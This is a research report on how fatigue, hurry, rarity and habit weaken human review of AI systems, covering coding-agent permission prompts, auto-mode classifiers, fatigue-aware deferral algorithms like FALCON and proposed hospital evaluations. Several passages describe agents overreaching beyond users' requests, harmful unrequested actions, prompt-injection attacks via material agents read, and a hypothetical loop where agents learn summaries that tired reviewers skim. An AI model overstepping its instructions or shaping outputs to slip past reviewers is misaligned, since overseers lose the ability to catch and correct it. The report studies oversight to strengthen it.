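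People could also miss dangerous commands partly because they are rare, as happens with airport screeners. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They did so even though most of these requests were harder to recognise, because the danger lay in earlier steps, such as copying private data into the file the agent now wanted to send. The people and tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion, but Anthropic's testers might have caught more if they had expected danger.

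Low stakes may explain much of the low overall rate. The testers weren't working on their own code, and approving a deletion is reasonable if there is nothing of value to delete. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. But low stakes would explain the decline only if testers became more convinced during the session that nothing mattered.

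The people who reach 50 prompts may also differ from those who don't, because a tester who reads every command gets through fewer of them in an hour. In an invented example, half the testers are careful and refuse 32% of dangerous commands, the other half are quick and refuse 2%, and nobody tires or changes during the session. The early refusal rate is then 17%. If only a tenth of the people who reach 50 prompts are careful, the late rate is 5%. Selection alone could produce Anthropic's two figures this way, but the careful share would have to fall from a half to a tenth. That is a large drop, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

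Following the same people over time avoids much of this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of their records to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell.

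These changes happened over months, so fatigue within a single day can't explain them. Habit could explain them, and so could a growing workload, since the typical time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The reviewers may also have been right to trust the agents more, because the agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues favour habit because comments fell as approvals rose. That evidence is fairly weak, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

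### Separating tiredness from the other explanations

A better experiment would give every tester the same number of prompts, perhaps 80, and randomly place the dangerous one tenth or seventieth. If testers still missed it more often when it came seventieth, selection could not be the reason. The researchers could then compare this version with others that each change one thing.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
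|---|---|---|
| Two hours of hard work without prompts before the session | Tiredness | More misses even at the tenth prompt |
| New layout for the prompts halfway through | Habit | Fewer misses at the seventieth prompt |
| Several dangerous commands early on, which testers are told about | Rarity | Fewer misses at the seventieth prompt |
| Testers lose pay for approving a dangerous command | Low stakes | Fewer misses throughout |

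The first change is the clearest test of operator state because it tires people without getting them used to the prompts. A break after 50 prompts would be less clear, since it interrupts a habit as well as giving people a rest. The sessions should also include harmless commands that look unusual, so that researchers can distinguish a tester who recognises danger from one who has started refusing everything odd.

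If each tester is scored on one dangerous command, a study would need about 105 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 17% to 5%, and about 370 per group for a fall from 17% to 10%. Anthropic's study was therefore large enough to test at least some of these explanations, if it had been designed to do so.

### Thirty seconds to answer

Hurry is easier to study because an experimenter can impose it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three studies in which a total of 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

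Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others. Accepting a wrong answer resembles approving a dangerous command, because to avoid either mistake a person has to notice a problem with what the AI proposed.

The second study tested time pressure on 485 people. Of these, 228 were randomly assigned a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The table shows the share of correct answers. Its last two rows cover only the 315 "AI users", who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

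| Help available | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None, all participants | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct AI answer, AI users | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Faulty AI answer, AI users | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every row. Hurried AI users who received a correct answer still did better than unhurried people without help. AI users who received a faulty answer did far worse than people without help, with or without the time limit. AI users had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so comparing them with the first row is a little unfair. Comparing correct with faulty answers avoids this problem because the researchers randomised which one people received.

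Hurry did not clearly make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its faulty advice 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. But the study counted late answers as incorrect, and people who ran out of time couldn't follow the advice, which may have lowered the second figure. Permission prompts have no such limit, and a developer in a hurry can clear one with a single click. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described often approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

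In Shaw and Nave's third study, one group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in a control group. This makes it more plausible that low stakes reduced refusals in Anthropic's study. It also suggests a weakness of permission prompts in ordinary work, where a developer may learn only days later, or never, that a command did damage.

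### Better prompts or fewer prompts

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame poor reviewing on the design of agents. A good reviewer has to stay alert, follow the agent's plan and know the work well enough to spot a mistake. Agents wear down reviewers' attention by producing more text than anyone can follow and interrupting them with repeated requests. People who leave the work to the agent also get less practice at it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation.

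The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If developers then train the agent on approvals, it learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer checks even less. This is biased label noise, since the errors favour whatever tired people let through. The risk is plausible, but the paper presents no case of it happening. The evidence on lost skill is also mixed, since the colonoscopy results from Poland and Norway conflict.

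Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents present related actions together, so that people review one batch instead of twenty separate actions, and ask the reviewer for a reason before a risky approval. They also suggest that employers schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images. Anthropic did this once per session. Doing it during ordinary work would show how approvals change over a real day, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge performance.

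There is some evidence that better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues compared four designs, each with 20 reviewers.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
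| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information around the consequence could be chance, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. With the best design, people still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, in short sessions where half of all requests were unsafe. This design was also more demanding than the plain prompt. At the speeds measured, answering 100 prompts would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and the extra effort might bring back the fatigue that the design was meant to counter.

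Anthropic has responded by removing most of the prompts. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that makes it the default on every plan. In auto mode, a classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

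Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It also commissioned the tester study and published it to support a decision about its own product. In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

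Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But developers may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

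Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much smaller difference between people and automated review. The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Judging from Yan's figures, people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. With only 18 actions and such frequent overreach, people had little chance to get tired or to get used to the prompts.

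A third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and they approved most of the overreach that went through. Giving people more control therefore doesn't help much if they use it to postpone the decision.

For routine commands in long sessions, the evidence favours automated checks. Even if developers were four times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would catch about 54% of dangerous commands, far below auto mode's 89%. The realistic alternative to automated checks is often no check at all. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and automatic approval of every action contributed to the damage in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files.

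Automation doesn't resolve Mitchell and colleagues' worry about skill. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so developers who rarely look at routine commands will have to judge the most difficult ones. Better prompts make most sense for these reviews. Five prompts in Hossain and colleagues' best design would take less than three minutes, and a reviewer who sees only the risky cases has more reason to expect danger. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their own remedies, so the two sides disagree more about what the remaining reviewers need than about using such checks.

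In a simulation described in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more actions to a simulated human reviewer made the system safer up to a point and less safe beyond it. The researchers designed the reviewer to get worse as requests piled up, and they offer the result as a reason to run the experiment with real people.

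## An algorithm that sends fewer cases to a tired reviewer

If reviewers become less accurate with every request they answer, a system could limit how many it sends them. *Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. A few recent versions also account for the person getting tired.

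Researchers have tested these versions only on simulated people and recorded answers, and none of the tests measured how tired anyone was. The results therefore show what such a system could do if fatigue worked as the researchers assume.

### A constant reviewer

For any single case, the system should choose whoever is more likely to be right:

send the case to the reviewer if P(reviewer right | case) ≥ P(AI right | case)

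If an AI has a 60% chance of classifying a tissue slide correctly and a pathologist gets 80% of such slides right, the slide should go to the pathologist. Most methods estimate the pathologist's accuracy once, from past answers, and use that estimate all day. If the pathologist's actual accuracy has dropped to 55% by evening, the system still sends them such slides.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already sent to the reviewer in the current session and uses that count when deciding whether to send the next one.

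This turns a series of separate choices into a *Markov decision process*, in which a system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. FALCON's state is the current case and the count. Its action is to use the AI or the reviewer, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each referral adds 1 to the count, so it also affects the reviewer's later accuracy.

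The process is *constrained* because the number of referrals has to stay within limits. For example, if the limits are 55 and 65 in a session of 100 cases, the AI handles about 40.

The training method, PPO-Lagrangian, has two parts. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the system through many simulated sessions and raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected. It also caps the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky sessions can't change the policy too much. The Lagrangian part adds a penalty for breaking the limits. If the system sends too many cases, the penalty on the excess rises until it outweighs the extra accuracy, then falls once the system is within the limit. A second penalty works the same way for sending too few.

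### A session of 100 cases

FALCON's simulated reviewers first warm up and then tire. If ρ is the number of cases the reviewer has received and L is the length of the session, accuracy is

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / rL)², up to ρ = rL

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − mL)]), after that

In the first line, accuracy rises quadratically from its starting value w₀ to its peak. In the second, it falls towards the floor w_base along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The peak comes at a fraction r of the session, and the decline is steepest at a fraction m. The parameter k sets how steep the decline is.

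The paper plots three examples. The second has w₀ = 0.8, w_peak = 0.95, w_base = 0.5, k = 0.09, m = 0.5 and r = 0.025. In a session of 100 cases, it gives these accuracies:

| Cases already sent | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 50 | 72.5% |
| 75 | 54% |
| 100 | 50% |

An AI that is right 75% of the time on every case becomes more accurate than the reviewer after about 47 referrals. If the system sends the first 48 cases to the reviewer and leaves the other 52 to the AI, together they get about 81% right. The AI alone would get 75% right, and the reviewer alone about 72%.

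Real cases vary in difficulty, which gives the system a reason to save the reviewer for the hard ones. Suppose that easy and hard cases alternate, and that the AI is right on 85% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. A system that considers only the current case refers it whenever the reviewer is more likely than the AI to be right. Early in the session, this includes most of the easy cases, where the reviewer is only slightly better than the AI, and each referral makes the reviewer less accurate on all later cases. This system refers 58 cases and gets 83.1% of all cases right. A system that refers only the 50 hard cases gets 86.4% right.

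The example assumes, as FALCON's simulation does, that the reviewer does equally well on easy and hard cases. If the reviewer, like the AI, were 20 points worse on the hard cases, the reviewer's advantage over the AI would be the same on both, and there would be no point in saving the reviewer for the hard ones.

### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images. One is a one-stage method, which trains the classifier and the referral rule together, and another is a two-stage method, which trains them separately. The other two, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, adapt to a new person from a small sample of that person's answers.

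The paper plots accuracy against workload and summarises each curve by the area under it. This area is the average accuracy over every division of work, from the reviewer doing everything to the AI doing everything.

| Images | Best other method | FALCON | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 71.0 | 74.0 | 3.0 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 83.2 | 84.1 | 0.9 |
| Flickr10K (emotions in photographs) | 63.3 | 64.4 | 1.1 |
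| MiceBone (collagen fibres) | 84.6 | 86.1 | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the researchers also varied how fast the reviewer tired, and trained each method on the fatigue pattern it would be tested on. FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 points with a reviewer who stayed above 80% accuracy, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

FALCON's advantage over other methods probably does not come from tracking fatigue. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on the number of cases received. If two systems each send 50 cases in a session, the reviewer's expected number of correct answers is the same for both, whichever cases they send and whenever they send them. At a matched workload, nearly all of the difference between methods must therefore come from the cases the AI keeps.

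The best policy for a given number of referrals is then to send the cases that the AI is most likely to get wrong, which requires no knowledge of fatigue. All four competing methods learn more complicated rules, so the paper doesn't show whether FALCON would beat this simple one. Knowing the fatigue curve does help in choosing *how many* cases to send, as in the example with 50 and 58 referrals. But FALCON works within limits that largely fix that number in advance.

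### What the simulated reviewers leave out

Timing would matter more if FALCON's simulated reviewers could recover within a session. They can't, so a reviewer who has waited an hour for the next case is as tired as one who has just finished the last. Their fatigue resets only between sessions, to represent a night's sleep. A system trained this way can't learn that a reviewer who is struggling in the late morning might be useful again after lunch.

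The simulation also spreads wrong answers evenly over the other classes. A tired simulated pathologist who misjudges a cancer on a colon slide is as likely to call it normal tissue as a harmless growth, whereas real people tend to confuse things that look alike. Some mistakes are also much more dangerous than others, but FALCON's reward counts every error equally, so FALCON could raise accuracy while more cancers go unnoticed.

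The shape of the curve has fairly weak support. The paper cites an article by Steven Estes for the sigmoid decline, but that article is about *subjective* mental workload, which is how loaded people feel, not how many mistakes they make. The assumed declines are also very large. On the emotion photographs, every simulated reviewer peaks at 80% or more and falls towards a floor of 30–40% with fatigue. By comparison, the radiology residents' rate of major discrepancies rose by only about one percentage point at the end of the night.

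Under the heading of real-world human studies, Zhang and colleagues test FALCON on a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the person in the test was simulated and was classifying colon slides, not mammograms. The much larger breast-screening study also found no clear fall in cancer detection.

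### Tracking answers instead of counting cases

Mou and colleagues do not assume a particular curve. Their system learns from the order of the cases and from whether the reviewer was right on earlier referrals, so it can respond to a reviewer who gets worse for an hour and then recovers, if someone checks the answers soon enough.

The researchers searched the records of 2,571 online workers, who had each labelled 200 small pictures, for people whose accuracy changed. Only 18 (0.7%) got more than 10 percentage points worse in the second half of their session, and half of those had failed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers chose three of the 18 and replayed the answers these workers had given. The system beat a method that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

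Even these gains are somewhat inflated, because during training the simulated version of each person followed an accuracy curve built from the same 200 answers that the researchers later replayed. The system had in effect already learned when each person would get worse. In the simulated tests, removing all feedback on past answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the pattern in advance.

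The test on chest X-rays is more informative because it shows that the system's referrals changed over the week only after Mou and colleagues amplified the variation in the simulated radiologist's accuracy. They took the pattern of decline from the Swiss study of residents' reports and first rescaled it to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range of accuracy among individual radiologists on several findings. This was too little variation to change the referrals, so they widened the range to 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test.

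Fatigue should change who handles a case only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI when rested but less accurate when tired. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 88% to 85% should still get every case on which the AI would be right 70% of the time. Tracking fatigue is therefore most useful when the reviewer and the AI have similar accuracy.

### A trial with real reviewers

A trial should compare FALCON with the simple rule of sending reviewers the AI's least certain cases, up to the same number per session. A third condition should combine the simple rule with scheduled breaks, because a break might do more good than any algorithm. Each reviewer should work under all three conditions on different days, in random order. The correct answers should come from something other than the reviewers' judgement, such as a biopsy.

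The system would also have to send a few randomly chosen cases throughout each session. If it mostly sends hard cases late in the day, the reviewer's accuracy will drop even without fatigue, and a system that learns from past answers would wrongly attribute that drop to fatigue.

A study would need about 27,000 cases per condition to have 80% power to detect a gain as small as FALCON's 0.9 points on colon slides, if each condition used different cases. For a five-point gain, it would need about 1,300 per condition. Both numbers would be higher if the same reviewer gave several of the answers.

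The mix of referred cases also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that common referral methods send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class. They asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not. People who received mostly one class did worse on that class than people who received an even mix, whereas the low-prevalence effect would predict more errors on the rare class. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even split and began to doubt their correct answers. A system that changes the mix of cases it refers during the day could therefore alter a reviewer's accuracy independently of fatigue.

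Knowing that the AI abstained on a case can also affect a reviewer's accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who had this information made significantly more false-negative errors. FALCON's curve also has no penalty for boredom, although both too little work and too much can impair performance, according to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*.

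### A model of surveillance operators from 2013

The idea of adapting work to a tired person is older than FALCON. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which a drone collects evidence from several regions and a person decides whether anything is wrong in each. The system suggests how long to spend on each decision and when to rest. The person's answers also influence where the drone flies next, so the person is both reviewer and operator.

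The paper measures fatigue by sleep instead of workload. It uses a model called SAFTE, in which alertness is a reservoir of 2,880 units that drains by 30 units for every hour awake, with a correction for the body clock. With the paper's default values, a person who got up at seven is about 96% effective at eleven in the morning and 69% effective at three the next morning. Decision time is the fully rested time divided by effectiveness, so decisions take about 44% longer at three in the morning.

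Srivastava and colleagues convert this into a change in the drift rate, the speed at which a person gathers evidence in the drift-diffusion model. If a person's drift rate falls from 1 to about 0.46 while the bound stays at 1.5, decisions take 44% longer and the error rate rises from 4.7% to about 20%.

The paper's formula gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake. It makes the bound proportional to the drift rate, so a person who gathers evidence more slowly also needs less of it and decides faster. Slower decisions then require a higher drift rate, so tired people in the model take longer to start but gather evidence faster than rested people. Keeping the bound fixed would remove the problem.

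The design includes rest, which FALCON lacks. If the person has been busy for more than 85% of the recent past, the system suggests a pause long enough to bring that share down to 70%. The researchers tried it only in a simulated mission with four regions.

### Counts, schedules and smartwatches

Each of these systems needs an estimate of the reviewer's state. It could use a count of referrals, which it already has and which reveals nothing about anyone's health. But the count is the same whether the reviewer slept for three hours or eight, and it leaves out any work they do elsewhere.

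Work schedules add some of the missing information. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue*, combined working hours with health checks for 314 employees of a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer to identify the 78 who scored highest on a fatigue questionnaire. Their model correctly flagged 61 of the 78 (78%), but it also flagged 71 of the other 236 employees (30%), so more than half of the people it flagged were not in the high-fatigue group. Because the data cover months of overtime and only one questionnaire per person, a hospital couldn't use the model to decide at which hour of the night to stop sending cases to a reviewer.

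Smartwatches can monitor a person throughout a shift. *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used 1,542 shift records from 110 staff at a hospital in Taipei. It counted a shift as fatiguing if the person's questionnaire score rose unusually far from start to end, which happened in 5.5% of records. The best model had an AUC of 0.838, but its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged only about 53% across detection levels. Nurses supplied 88% of the records and physicians under 5%, and only 8% of the records came from night shifts.

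Both models predict how tired people say they are. A referral system has to predict how often reviewers will be wrong, which neither study measured. If tired people compensate by trying harder, a system using an accurate fatigue sensor would take cases away from reviewers who were still judging them well.

Measuring accuracy directly avoids this problem, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest doing so by mixing in "control" tasks with known answers. But distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% with 80% power takes about 200 known cases at each of the two stages, far more than a reviewer could fit into a shift alongside real work. An organisation could pool results over many shifts to estimate a typical curve, but it could rarely tell from control tasks alone that a particular reviewer had become unreliable during a given shift.

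An employer could do more with the data the more personal it is. Wang and Chen's model uses blood pressure, cholesterol and drinking habits, and they say it should not be used to evaluate or punish staff. They also warn of function creep, in which an organisation starts using data for purposes other than the original one. Mou and colleagues raise the same concern about records of who was right and when, and want those records used only for the referral decision.

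Misuse would also make the estimates worse. Both fatigue models were trained on questionnaires, and employees who lose overtime or get a bad performance review for reporting tiredness will stop reporting it. Reviewers paid by the case will stop too, because they lose income whenever the system sends them fewer cases.

A count of referrals since the last break and a curve pooled over many reviewers seem the best choice for a first system. They are cruder than a smartwatch, but nobody has shown that it predicts errors any better. Reviewers who know they slept badly could ask for fewer cases, provided they don't lose pay for asking.

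## Evaluations and rules that take account of operator state

A count of referrals is useful only if someone has measured how accuracy changes as the count rises. An evaluation can't measure this if it scores the model on stored inputs and tests the reviewers separately in the daytime. No published study seems to have tested an AI system with the same operators and reviewers both rested and tired, so the test described here is a proposal and its numbers are invented.

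### A crossed test

Suppose a hospital wants to test the infection model at its intake desk. It hires actors to play patients from written cases, so the researchers know every symptom each patient has. Every nurse takes notes in two sessions, one at the start of a shift after two days off and one in the last two hours of a third night in a row. Half the nurses see one set of patients when rested and a second set when tired, and the other half see the reverse, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for an effect of fatigue. Half the nurses also do the tired session first, so that practice can't hide a decline, as it may have done in Rivas-Vidal and colleagues' study of short sleep.

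The model then produces an estimate from each note. Physicians review the estimates in two sessions, once while rested and once while tired. Each session mixes notes by rested and tired nurses in random order, and the physicians don't know which are which. No physician sees the same patient twice.

This gives four combinations of operator and reviewer. Testing nurses and physicians separately would be simpler, but a physician's chance of catching an error may depend on the nurse's state. A careful physician can notice when the model gives too little weight to a stiff neck that the nurse recorded. But if the nurse never asked about the neck, the note looks like that of a healthier patient, and even a rested physician may see no sign of the error. A test that gave physicians only rested nurses' notes would therefore overstate how well they catch errors.

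The third night combines the effects of long hours, lost sleep and the body clock. The hospital's real night shifts combine them too, so the test can measure how much accuracy the hospital loses, but it won't show which remedy would help. To measure the effect of hurry separately, the researchers could add a queue or a deadline to half the sessions. Tests of other systems could have sonographers scan the same volunteers early and late in a shift, or have chatbot users work on problems with known answers.

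If the model misses 4% of serious infections when nurses are rested and 12% when they are tired, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 180 infected patients per state. Those 360 patients would produce about 29 misses. Showing each miss to two rested and two tired physicians gives 58 judgements per state, and about 42 per state would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of misses that physicians overlook. A real study would need more patients and judgements, because notes by the same nurse resemble each other, as do judgements of the same note.

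The physicians also need to see plenty of correct estimates. Research on rare targets suggests that people find more errors when they expect them, so a session in which half the estimates were wrong would overstate how well physicians catch errors in practice. Researchers should also count how often physicians overrule correct estimates, since a physician who distrusted every estimate would catch every error.

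### When everyone is tired at once

Suppose that in the test, rested physicians fail to catch 40% of the model's misses and tired ones fail to catch 70%, whichever nurse wrote the note. The table shows the share of infected patients whom both the model and the physician miss.

| | Rested physician | Tired physician |
|---|---|---|
| Rested nurse (model misses 4%) | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Tired nurse (model misses 12%) | 4.8% | 8.4% |

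The average of the four cells is 4.4%, but this is the wrong figure to report, because the hospital's real work doesn't divide into equal quarters. If nurses and physicians work the same shifts, they are mostly tired at the same time. Say that both are tired for 30% of patients and both are rested for the other 70%. Then

escaped errors = 0.7 × 1.6% + 0.3 × 8.4% ≈ 3.6%

A hospital that had only the separate averages would get a lower answer. Over the whole day, the model misses 6.4% of infections and physicians fail to catch 49% of misses, and multiplying these gives 3.1%. The missing half a point is the covariance of the two rates:

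0.3 × 0.7 × (12% − 4%) × (70% − 40%) ≈ 0.5%

Multiplying failure rates is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Here they don't, because the physician is at their worst in the same hours when the model most needs checking. The 30% of the work done while the physician is tired accounts for 69% of the escaped errors.

Multiplying averages is still much more accurate than testing only rested people, which would have given 1.6%. But its error grows as an organisation adds safeguards. If a second physician on the same shift checks every estimate, multiplying the averages gives a rate of escaped errors of 1.5%, about half the rate without the second check, when the actual rate would be 2.2%. Even the 2.2% figure assumes that two equally tired physicians overlook different things.

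The hospital could also reduce escaped errors without making anyone less tired. By the same arithmetic, if nurses and physicians were never tired at the same time, with each group still tired for 30% of patients, escaped errors would fall from 3.6% to 2.9%. Staggered shifts would achieve only part of this reduction, because the body clock makes most people perform worse at five in the morning whenever they started work. A remote physician in another time zone would come closer to the full reduction.

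### What to log

A crossed test covers one group of people in one month. To find out whether its results apply to other people and at other times, an organisation has to record some measure of operator state during ordinary work. Four items are easy to collect, and most already exist in a staff rota or the system's timestamps.

| Item | What it helps to detect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
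| Hour of the day | Effects of the body clock | Differences between night and day patients |
| Time since the shift started | Effects of long hours | Sleep before the shift |
| Cases handled since the last break | Time on task and workload | How hard the cases were |
| Time spent on each case | Hurry, or slowing from fatigue | Tired people who cut corners and take a normal amount of time |

Logs should record these for the operator and the reviewer separately, along with a code that links each person's cases without naming the person. Without that code, researchers couldn't tell whether night notes are shorter because staff are tired or because the people who work nights write short notes anyway. Logs should also keep both the model's output and the reviewer's final decision, as Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in its guide to human oversight.

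With such a log, developers can *replay* stored inputs, running a new model on old data and comparing its accuracy by hour or by length of shift. Replay takes few resources and lets developers test two models on exactly the same cases. But it includes inputs from tired operators only if someone collected data at night, and it leaves out the reviewer.

Replay also can't show how people would have reacted to the new system. The doctors in Wuhan withdrew the colonoscope more slowly when software monitored them, so old videos wouldn't have matched the footage the software received. A new chatbot might ask a tired patient questions that the old one didn't, and no stored conversation would contain the answers.

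Simulated users can answer new questions, but they don't get tired. A developer can tell one to leave out half the symptoms, but the result then depends on the developer's guess about how much tired people leave out. Simulated users also make better use of what they read than real people do. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, people often failed to use the models' correct suggestions. Simulation would be more useful after a crossed test has measured what tired people omit, because developers could then reproduce those omissions in thousands of simulated conversations.

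### Did the patients change, or the notes?

If logs by hour show that the model does worse at night, the notes may be worse or the patients may be different. The same ambiguity has come up with almost every type of evidence on fatigue. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) offers a way to separate these explanations, but it is about faults in data pipelines, not about people, so applying it to tired nurses is an inference.

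A case has true features, X, and recorded features, X*. The population determines X and the correct answer Y, while the recording process determines X* given X. The model receives only X*, and a change in either the population or the recording process can produce exactly the same change in X*.

The main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, and those customers are more likely to leave. It may also fall because a database fault has replaced some customers' listening records with zeros. Those customers are as loyal as before, but the model now treats them as likely to leave.

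The intake desk has the same problem. In the earlier example, the share of notes that mention chills falls from 9.5% when nurses are rested to 7% when they are tired. It would also fall to 7% if the nurses were rested but only 7.4% of patients had chills, instead of 10%. An alarm that monitored the notes would respond the same way in both cases, although only the first is a problem with the notes.

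Because the correct answers often arrive weeks later, engineers try to estimate a model's current accuracy from its inputs. One common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to those older cases with known answers that resemble the new inputs. It assumes that the population has changed. Another, optimal transport, matches new cases to old ones and assumes that only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues tried both on the streaming data. The table shows how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the true score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

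| What really changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but less accurate than assuming no change when it didn't. Neither was useful when both things changed, and night shifts probably change both the patients and the notes.

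Their own method reproduces the two changes separately on old cases with known answers. For the intake desk, the hospital would start with rested nurses' notes for patients whose diagnoses it knows. To imitate tired recording, it would delete chills from a random 26% of the notes that mention them, which lowers the recording rate from 95% to 70%. To imitate the night's patients, it would give more weight to cases that resemble them on facts the nurse's state doesn't affect, such as age or a machine-recorded temperature. The model's accuracy on these adjusted cases estimates its accuracy at night.

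The hospital can then repeat the calculation without the deletions:

repair gain = accuracy(night patients, rested notes) − accuracy(night patients, tired notes)

This is how much accuracy the model would regain if the nurses were better rested. If it is close to zero, the model does worse at night because the patients are harder, and longer breaks for the nurses wouldn't help.

Leest and colleagues tested the approach on 15 real datasets with simulated faults, and it generally gave the most accurate estimates. On 12 of these datasets, for example, its estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points when fields went missing, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change.

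A demonstration over twelve weeks of streaming data also shows that an alarm on inputs is not evidence of harm. In week 6, a failed database link removed customer details from a substantial share of records. This would set off an input alarm, but repairing the link would hardly have improved the predictions. A change in how the system coded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score. A hospital might likewise find that tired nurses write much shorter notes but the model's accuracy barely changes, because the missing words were unimportant.

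The method can also miss harm. In week 8 the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the method raised no alarm, apparently because the features it used for weighting didn't reflect whatever had changed. Similarly, night patients could be sicker than day patients of the same age and temperature, and weighting on those two features wouldn't capture the difference.

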